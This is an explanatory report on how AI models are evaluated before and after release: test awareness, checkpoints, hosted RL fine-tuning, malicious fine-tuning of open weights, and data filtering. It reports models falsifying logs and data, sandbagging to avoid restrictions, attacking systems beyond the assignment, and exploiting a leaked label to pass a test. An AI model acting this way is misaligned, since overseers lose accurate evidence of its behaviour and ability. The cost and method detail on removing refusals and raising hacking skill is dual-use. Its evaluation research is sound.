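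With so much test awareness and so little time, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In one simulated task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's simulation of staff tasks was more reassuring. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out those in which either model mentioned a test. The awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour.

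A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some runs the model attacked systems outside the assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes noticed real inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute could not yet tell how much this belief influenced the model.

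More awareness does not always come with better behaviour. In one test that OpenAI examined closely, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during RL, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Larger changes came between a late checkpoint of that RL and the released model.

| Test of o3 | Metagaming late in RL | Metagaming in released model | Misaligned actions late in RL | Misaligned actions in released model |
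|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring low on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The first row is a good reason to test behaviour late. A developer who tested only the earlier checkpoint would have expected the released model to falsify almost constantly, but it almost never did, even though the test pushed it hard towards a goal. However, the earlier checkpoint was running inside the company, where security had to allow for its 95% falsification rate. OpenAI is also unsure whether later training gave o3 better reasons for behaving well or taught it to stop writing down its old ones.

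### Effects on measured ability

Test awareness is less of a problem when evaluators want to know what a model can do. A model that recognises the test may try to pass it, and a high score still shows that it can do the task. The risk is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

The second row of the table shows a direct test of this. The researchers gave o3 questions and let it learn that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as developers removing the ability and not releasing the model. The released version deliberately scored low more often than the checkpoint from late in RL. In a version of the test where a low score would block release instead, test awareness did not rise during RL. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the consequences of a score out of the test materials, though a model may guess them. Ordinary dangerous-capability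 evaluations don't announce such consequences, so the 10.8% is not an estimate of how often models sandbag in practice.

Refusals can lower the score on a late test far more than that. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, the released Astra scored 63%. OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. The company attributes large changes in some of its biology scores mostly to safety training rather than to changes in what the model can do. Evaluators can address refusals by testing a helpful-only version, but sandbagging is harder to adjust for because a deliberate wrong answer may look like an honest mistake.

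A model that pays close attention to a test can also score too high. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, Astra had to judge which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI had accidentally left a label in the test environment, and some unfinished checkpoints used it to work out that only one candidate would bind. OpenAI found the problem by reading what the checkpoints had done, and is retiring the test partly because of it.

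Results from earlier checkpoints can help evaluators interpret the final score. Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks midway through RL and 55% at the end. The developer would have to find out whether the drop came from refusals, sandbagging, chance or a real loss of skill. Without the earlier result, the 55% might have looked normal. The comparison would miss sandbagging if the model held back equally at both points, or if its skill grew enough to offset the sandbagging.

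## What can customers add through hosted reinforcement fine-tuning?

Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning lets customers train a finished model further on a skill they choose. The customer supplies the tasks and a scoring rule, and the vendor runs the RL on its own machines. Because customers can create new versions after release, even a thorough test just before release can't measure every version that people will use. Vendors report little about how much customers gain, but other experiments suggest that training on about a thousand tasks can greatly improve a narrow skill.

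OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service, which trained a model that customers could use but not download. Thinking Machines Lab offers RL on much larger open-weight models. Customers can often download the trained model, so the provider may lose control of it.

### How a training job works

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes a process much like the RL that developers use themselves.

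1. The customer writes a grader, which is a scoring rule that gives each answer a number. It can compare the answer with a known one or have another model judge it.
2. The customer uploads up to 50,000 training tasks and a smaller set for measuring progress. OpenAI screens both sets automatically.
3. OpenAI's machines sample several answers to each task, score them with the grader, and update the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
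4. OpenAI saves checkpoints along the way and keeps the three that score best on the second set of tasks. The customer can pause the job, try a checkpoint and resume.
5. OpenAI runs safety tests on the finished model. If it passes, the customer can use it over the internet like any other OpenAI model.

The guide recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred tasks. In its worked example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half the reward depends on whether the model's verdict is right, and the other half on GPT-4o's grade for the explanation.

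The guide also includes a log entry from a real job with 20 steps. In step 10, the model made about 500 attempts, averaging 3,400 tokens each. If every step was similar, the whole job took about four hours and included about 10,000 attempts. OpenAI's *How billing works for the RFT API* prices core training at $100 per hour, so the job would have cost between $350 and $410, plus the cost of any model used as a grader. Xiaomi's MiMo run used at least 2,400 times as many tokens.

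OpenAI warns that RL can't help if the model never succeeds at the task. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails. But a grader can award partial credit, as the one in the worked example does, so a model that never fully succeeds can still learn. A customer who breaks a hard task into scorable parts may therefore get further than you would expect from a test that scores only complete solutions.

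### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, as the only model available for RL. Customers choose the tasks, the grader and a few settings, but OpenAI controls the training method.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the timetable for closing the service. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting new jobs from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027, and can use their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

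OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's retirement for October 23, 2026. If it kept to that date, the remaining customers no longer have a model they can train with RL.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Three weeks before OpenAI began closing its service, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers in at least 13 cloud regions could train o4-mini at lower prices. It also added three models that customers could use as graders. Microsoft has also offered RL on the more capable GPT-5, but only in a private preview.

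### More control over larger models

Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets customers choose the training method. According to InfoQ (2025), customers direct the training from their own Python programs, while the service handles scheduling, chips and checkpoints. Tinker trains a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, which makes training cheaper.

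Customers can use SFT as well as RL. If a model never solves a task, fine-tuning it on a few worked examples first can give RL some successes to build on, as it did for Qu's Qwen3 model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* page listed more than 20 models in mid-November 2026. The table shows six of them, with prices per million tokens. The last column gives the estimated cost of a job as large as the one in OpenAI's log, excluding the small cost of reading the prompts.

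| Model | Total parameters | Generating text | Training | Estimated cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $0.84 | $0.74 | $53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $0.81 | $1.46 | $77 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.00 | $1.50 | $85 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | $3.60 | $4.98 | $290 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $12.15 | $14.58 | $900 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $25.00 | $32.00 | $1,900 |

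A customer could also afford a much longer run. At Tinker's prices, giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as much cybersecurity practice as Xiaomi gave each of its larger models (roughly 30,000 long attempts) would cost around $30,000 to $40,000. The cost could be lower, because much of an agent's record is tool output that the model doesn't have to generate, or higher, because the customer pays for the model to reread that record at each turn. The customer would also have to build the tasks and run the software that the agent works on.

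Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that, for models small enough for customers to train themselves, Tinker costs about two to four times as much as renting the chips directly. Its main advantage is that customers don't have to manage a large group of chips, which is difficult for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Fine-tuning also takes less expertise than it once did. When Thinking Machines Lab launched its Inkling model in July 2026, it showed the model acting as an agent to fine-tune itself through Tinker. The job took about 27 minutes and improved the model's score on its chosen objective. A customer still needs good tasks and a sound way to score them, but an agent can now do at least some of the programming.

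### How much do customers gain?

The gains that vendors publish are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, its launch announcement for o4-mini, reports that the company Accordance achieved a 40% increase in performance on tax and accounting work. If the model started at 50%, its final score could be 70% or 90%, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Vendors also have a reason to publicize their most successful customers.

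BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* mentions that early users of Tinker included a Princeton group that trained models to prove mathematical theorems and a Stanford group that trained one to reason about chemistry. These examples show the range of work people do with the service, but not how much RL improved the models.

Xiaomi's experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model gives a better idea of what a customer might achieve, although Xiaomi ran the training itself. RL on about 1,000 cybersecurity tasks raised the model's score by about 16 points. Tinker offers Qwen3.5-9B, the model Xiaomi started from, but a customer might not get the same gain without the long SFT stage that Xiaomi ran before RL. At Tinker's price, that stage alone would cost about $113,000.

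Other customers may gain very little. RL barely improved Yang and colleagues' command-line agent in two of their runs. Reward design and earlier training can matter as much as the money spent, so a provider can't estimate a job's risk from its size alone.

A high reward can also be misleading. OpenAI tells customers to inspect the tuned model because it may satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. A provider can use a job's reward curve as a reason to look more closely, but the curve can't replace a test on new tasks.

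### What do providers check?

OpenAI publicly describes more checks than Thinking Machines does. At launch, OpenAI limited RL to organisations whose identity it had verified. It screens the uploaded tasks, but its guide describes no separate screening of the grader. After training, OpenAI assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories and blocks the model from use if too many responses in any category fail. It also screens the version saved when a customer pauses a job for safety.

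Most of the categories cover offensive or abusive content, such as hate, harassment, sexual material, violence and self-harm. One covers instructions for illegal acts, and others cover sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's rules. None is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could become much better at finding software flaws and still pass all 13, because they measure what the model will produce, not how skilled it is.

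These checks do address a separate risk, that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. When OpenAI launched the service, VentureBeat warned customers that, according to research, fine-tuned models may be easier to talk into breaking their rules. OpenAI's tests could catch a model that had become more willing to give illegal advice, even if the customer didn't intend this.

Thinking Machines initially approved Tinker's users from a waiting list. BGR suggested that this vetting could help prevent abuse, but it lasted only a few months. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the service had become generally available.

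Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right "but not the obligation" to monitor what customers do, by software or by hand. The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. Customers must confirm that they are not under sanctions and must not use the service unlawfully or to promote violence or harm. The rules set no specific limits on cybersecurity or biology. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of Inkling.

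These terms leave Thinking Machines free to monitor customers closely or hardly at all. Outsiders can't tell from the terms how often the company reviews jobs, or what it would do about a customer whose model was rapidly improving at hacking.

### Did the developers test versions tuned by customers?

Thinking Machines Lab tested part of this risk before it released Inkling. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes testing versions of the model with refusals suppressed on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available.

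Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that these versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks. This is good evidence about what the models could already do, but weaker evidence about what they could learn, because training a model to comply gives it little practice at the hazardous task itself. The model card doesn't mention testing a version after further RL of the kind a customer might run.

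For example, removing a model's refusals might show that it can find software flaws, but not whether RL could teach it to turn those flaws into working attacks. To test that, evaluators would have to give the model the kind of RL training a determined customer could buy.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the decision to let customers fine-tune a model can itself call for new testing.

The question is more complicated when one company hosts another's model. Moonshot develops Kimi-K3.1-Pro, for example, but Thinking Machines trains customers' versions of it. Moonshot may not know what those customers are doing, and Thinking Machines disclaims responsibility in its terms for other developers' models beyond making them available. Perhaps neither company will test the tuned versions.

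Customers can also start training before safety testing of the original model is finished. Thinking Machines Lab made Inkling 2 Small available for fine-tuning on November 5, while external safety testing was still under way (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company planned to publish the model's parameters the following week, once testing was complete. In the meantime, a customer could have trained a version more capable than the one the outside testers were examining.

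Thinking Machines regards hosted fine-tuning as a stage between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. It acknowledges that a misuser could do more harm with fine-tuning than with ordinary access, but argues that the risk is still lower than with open weights because the company can monitor customers and withdraw access. That argument held for Inkling 2 Small only while its weights were private, and customers' checkpoints were due to become downloadable at the same time as the model.

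### How much control does the provider have?

A provider that keeps the tuned model on its own machines can refuse the tasks, stop the training, test the result and monitor how the customer uses it. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI planned to do with every tuned version of o4-mini. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately to misuse it faces none of these obstacles.

A provider has less control over a tuned model if the customer can download it. Thinking Machines' terms allow customers to download the tuned parameters of certain open models, and suspending a customer's account does not disable a copy they have already downloaded. The provider's best chance to notice a dangerous model is during training, so a review that begins only after a complaint could easily come too late.

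Even a careful reviewer may not recognise a hazardous fine-tuning job. A security company might reward a model for reproducing flaws in the company's own software so that its engineers can fix them, and an attacker could upload similar tasks with the same scoring rule. Thinking Machines points out that the winners of a US government contest for automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. Blocking all such work would deprive defenders of a useful tool, so Thinking Machines proposes giving fine-tuning access to defenders it has vetted.

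The same difficulty arises in chemistry and biology. A drug company could reward a model for accurately predicting which molecules are toxic, intending to discard those molecules. This could make the model better at identifying harmful molecules, even if nothing in the uploaded tasks looked malicious.

Tinker's provider, Thinking Machines, may not see the scoring rule, because the customer's own program can calculate the rewards and send the company only the text and the numbers needed for the update. A reviewer can still read the attempts and see which ones the training favours, but has to infer what the customer is trying to teach.

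Screening for hazardous tasks also misses skills that improve indirectly, such as any hacking skill a model gains from practicing ordinary programming. Providers could look for this by running the same short test of hacking skill before and after each job. If each version of the model attempts 100 tasks once, scores are near 50% and the results are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A provider that flagged every job where the score rose by at least 12 points would wrongly flag about 5% of the jobs that left hacking skill unchanged. With 400 tasks, it could lower the threshold to 6 points and keep the same rate of false alarms.

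The provider could use rises in test scores to decide which customers to ask about their work and which models to examine before allowing a download. A rise wouldn't prove bad intent, since the security company would want its model to improve.

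## What can outsiders add to a model whose weights are public?

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run more reinforcement learning (RL) on it, with no provider to screen the tasks or watch the results. How much this adds depends largely on what the developer has already done. In 2025 OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could before publishing it. The model's biology scores rose, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web, but its hacking scores barely changed. Smaller models with less prior training have gained far more on narrow hacking tasks, in one case for about $121.

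Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which has made some models hard to retrain for harm but has done little for others. A developer can't take back weights that people have already copied, so it has to estimate what outsiders might add before it publishes them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have often judged the risk by testing how reliably the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these tests cover only the released version, which someone determined to misuse the model can change. They introduced malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which a tester trains a model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field. They applied it to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025.

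The researchers assumed a misuser with technical expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect specialised training data and at least a million dollars for computing. This person or group could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this misuser, the researchers used the RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

They first used further RL that rewarded compliance to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero. The model still did about as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained the model separately for biology and for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

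For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. If the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, it would probably be below "High" too.

### Biology

The biology training combined RL on specialist questions with practice at using a web browser. OpenAI then ran four tests of its own.

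| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
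| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 specialists | Clearly ahead of all three |

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On those, the model did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

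Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding browsing. The clearest case is the free-response test, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained one exceeded the expert score of 20%. Much of that gain came from knowledge the model already had. The researchers' early experiments had shown that the gap between the model and human experts was largest in finding mistakes in protocols, so they added training aimed at that skill, but the model still fell short of the experts.

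They also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't help. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what misusers could already do in biology, but would not significantly advance what the most capable models can do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. These were for high-school and university students, plus some without a difficulty rating. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test. OpenAI also used five emulated computer networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps and the model has to explore before it can act.

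The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on the emulated networks unless OpenAI gave them hints.

The researchers also had gpt-oss imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped, but only in large numbers. They estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Making that many attempts is practical on a private copy of a program but risky on a live network.

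The two changes that had raised the biology scores helped little with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, overlooked hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent skills, so the researchers were not surprised that practice on hacking challenges added little.

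Their explanation is plausible, but 264 challenges may have been too few. In other experiments, persistence and recovery from mistakes are among the skills that RL improves most, so a larger and more varied set of long tasks might have taught gpt-oss what it lacked. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much had the developer left to add?

If extensive RL before release explains the small gain, outsiders should be able to improve a base model or a lightly trained assistant more. This is an inference, because OpenAI tested only one model, which was already heavily trained. It fits the results from small models, some of which more than doubled their scores on hacking tasks after further training. But those tests were narrower and closer to the training tasks, which would produce larger gains regardless of the model's earlier training.

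A model that has already been through RL may still have much to gain from further training. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had been through large-scale RL, and new mid-training and RL still produced a much more capable successor of the same size. An outsider with a seven-figure budget could pay for some mid-training and some RL.

For a developer, the implications of a low score before release therefore depend on how much RL the model has had. If it has had little, outsiders may be able to raise the score with few resources. After a great deal of RL, they will probably need better tasks, better methods or much more computing power than the developer used.

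### What OpenAI's test may have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their results may fall short of the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harness gave the model only basic tools, while other researchers have had better results with harnesses that track an attack's progress and assign parts of it to separate agents. Because many hazardous abilities depend on knowledge, a misuser might also gain more from further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out than from RL.

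The 0% on the emulated networks is hard to interpret because a model can improve at individual steps of such long tasks and still score zero. Partial credit for each stage would have been more informative.

OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so their scores were probably lower than someone misusing them could achieve. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. The underestimated scores also make it harder to conclude how dangerous open-weight models were as a group.

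The comparison is also out of date. In August 2025, o3 was a reasonable stand-in for closed models' hacking ability, but a year later OpenAI's Astra was far more capable. The 2025 scores also don't reflect what anyone with the gpt-oss weights can now do using newer harnesses, larger collections of tasks and training data written by much stronger models.

### Have developers tested later releases this way?

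In 2025, few developers publicly reported testing their open-weight models after someone had tampered with them. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports for widely downloaded model families from ten developers. Six of the reports mentioned filtering training data for safety, but only OpenAI's, for gpt-oss, described tests of a tampered model. The researchers note that developers may run such tests without reporting them.

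The survey covers releases up to October 2025, so it leaves out the more capable open-weight models of 2026. One of those is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab tested without refusals. Those tests resemble the first stage of OpenAI's study but not the second, in which OpenAI trained the model on the hazardous task itself.

Government evaluators have tested some models. NIST, the US standards agency, published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32% and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code in 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from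 attempting attacks.

Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network attack. The exercise differed from those in OpenAI's study, where every model scored zero, so the results aren't directly comparable, but open-weight models have clearly improved a lot since then. Scores like these measure the capabilities an outsider would start with. Evaluators would have to train the model further to estimate how capable an outsider might make it.

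Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next model, on a hacking test, having removed hacking material from the training of only one. The published scores show how much the removal weakened the model, but not how quickly someone could train the skill back in.

Some developers now support stricter testing in principle. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the models in the survey, has since worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a set of guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework lists malicious fine-tuning among the main risks of open release. It recommends that developers of open-weight models act at lower capability levels than developers of closed ones, because monitoring and restricted access won't be available to reduce the risk.

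### Free tools for further training

OpenAI assumed in its study that someone misusing a model would have strong RL software and would collect the training data. Some of this is now free to download. Xiaomi published the results of its own RL run, along with its 9-billion-parameter model, about 7,000 training tasks with ways to score them, the software that runs the training, and a simple harness. The tasks include roughly 3,000 in software engineering, 2,000 in website building, 1,000 in office work and 1,000 in reproducing known software flaws.

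Xiaomi released its task collection publicly so that other researchers could reproduce and extend its work. The collection contains almost four times as many cybersecurity tasks as OpenAI had for gpt-oss, but they all involve one kind of skill, while OpenAI's covered several.

Universities have run similar experiments with little money. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to gain administrator rights on a Linux test machine, starting from an ordinary user's account. They wanted a model that security staff could run on their own computers, so that private data would stay there. They tested each version ten times on each of 12 scenarios. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on code-breaking puzzles with a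 single graphics chip. The table compares both results with those of Xiaomi's small model.

| Task | Measure | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing software flaws (9B model) | Average score | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Gaining administrator rights (4B model) | Success within 20 rounds | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Code-breaking puzzles (8B model) | pass@8 | 35% | Not used | 88% |

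Normann and colleagues estimate that the final versions of their two training stages cost $121 in total. This estimate excludes the other versions they trained while looking for the best method, so a first attempt would cost more. Each success with the finished model cost about one-eightieth as much as a success with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

These gains are large but narrow. Ten of the 12 Linux scenarios involved types of weakness that the model had practised on, although with different details, and it solved all ten every time. It succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts on the one type that the researchers had deliberately held back from training. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, solved that scenario every time without any special training, so the small model probably lacked knowledge that RL could not supply.

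The Linux model also fell short of the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded in all 120 attempts. The researchers gained a small, private model that could do one task almost as well. That could still matter to someone who wants to misuse a model and avoid a company's monitoring.

Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because the largest models are expensive to run and train. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that even the most compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run, and training it would take more. But outsiders can rent computing power instead of buying it. At the hosted prices in Thinking Machines Lab's November list, giving Kimi K3.1 Pro as much cybersecurity practice as Xiaomi gave its large models would cost roughly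 $190,000 to $260,000. That is well below the budget in OpenAI's study, though a hosting company could notice and stop the job.

Free software helps less with biology, because a program can't easily check whether a laboratory plan would work. Someone training a model for biological misuse would still have to find experts or rely on exam questions, which are a poor substitute for success in the laboratory.

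### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A model's refusals are easy to train away. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist further training, including methods meant to erase knowledge a model has already learned. According to Casper and colleagues, other teams have usually undone these methods within dozens of training steps, and the best have lasted several hundred steps. A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data.

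The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers removed material related to biological threats, about 8–9% of the data, and trained language models from scratch on the rest. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on ordinary tests. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on more than 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

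That is far more resistance than earlier methods achieved, but 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded group. One step of Xiaomi's RL used about ten times as many, though those tokens came from the model's own attempts, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be a greater obstacle, but nobody knows how difficult it would be.

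A filtered model can also look up the information that was removed from its training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a relevant text. This is a serious weakness of filtering now that agents can search the web, and browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology. A model that was never trained on a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources on it, as people are with subjects they haven't studied, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

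OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. For gpt-oss, the company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. It had not cut biology text this way for o4-mini, which did about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology once both models had stopped refusing, but the two were about equal.

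The reduction evidently did little to limit the model's knowledge. Wallace and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, a misuser might not quickly gain much by adding the missing text back. Halving a collection is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, since a model may learn most of what matters from the remaining half. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it is a reason not to assume that any filter will work.

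Filtering failed more clearly in a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that an ability the model's developers had tried to filter out returned after very little further training. Casper and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the filter may explain such differences. The effect of removing a whole field of science seems to last, but a model can more easily reconstruct a narrow topic from related material left in its training data.

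Hacking is a hard case because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found hacking material in both the mid-training data and the RL tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed it and kept the general programming material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained on the hacking material.

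The filtered model fails in 19% of cases instead of 9.5%, but it still outperforms its predecessor. Someone misusing the model who can retry a task may hardly notice the difference. If every task were equally hard, the filtered model would succeed 96% of the time with two attempts, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered model with one. But if the filtered model always fails the same 19% of tasks, extra attempts won't help. Scores for repeated attempts would show which case is closer to the truth.

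The part of the skill learned through practice may also be the easiest to restore. Knowledge from pretraining is expensive to restore, but an outsider can replace missing RL tasks with public ones. Xiaomi's small model gained more points on its cybersecurity test from such practice than Moonshot took away by removing RL tasks. But the small model took a different test and started much lower, where gains are easier, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro would recover as quickly.

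Moonshot could test how much protection the filtering gives by putting the filtered and unfiltered versions through the same further RL on hacking tasks and comparing them as they train. If the filtered version caught up after a few days of training, the filtering would have given very little protection. If it stayed behind, or caught up only after a long and expensive run, the filtering would be a real obstacle to people without large budgets.

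### A release that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model as a service can correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside tests that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy, change and pass on downloaded weights without the developer's knowledge.

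Suppose a developer learns one month after release that its model is far better at hacking than the tests had indicated. If the developer controls the model, it can withdraw it or add safeguards that day. If the weights are public, people can keep misusing the model until a better one replaces it, which might be 18 months after release. If the harm occurs at a steady rate, the same testing error leads to 18 times as much harm when the weights are public.

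The harm might also grow over that time, because outsiders keep improving the model. If one skilled group trains a dangerous version and publishes it, people who don't know how to train models can download it. Tse and colleagues add that when a developer publishes a corrected model, it reaches only the users who choose to install it.

A test before an open release therefore has to allow for methods that don't exist yet. The developer of a closed model can respond to better elicitation with new tests and safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people already have. An open release needs a larger safety margin from the start, and that margin has to account for the RL that other people will do.

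The testers also have to be at least as skilled as the people who might train the model after its release. OpenAI's testers plausibly were, but a small company or a university might do better to let a stronger outside team train its model before releasing the weights.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays the benefits. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let independent researchers check a developer's claims and let defenders run a capable model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. But a developer that waits can still publish later. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by giving a limited group access first. One stage could be hosted fine-tuning with few restrictions on training data, which would show the developer what people try to teach the model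 while the release plans can still change.

Comparing a new model only with existing open-weight models can also mislead. Suppose each release scores 3 points higher on a hacking test than the best open-weight model before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after ten releases the score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

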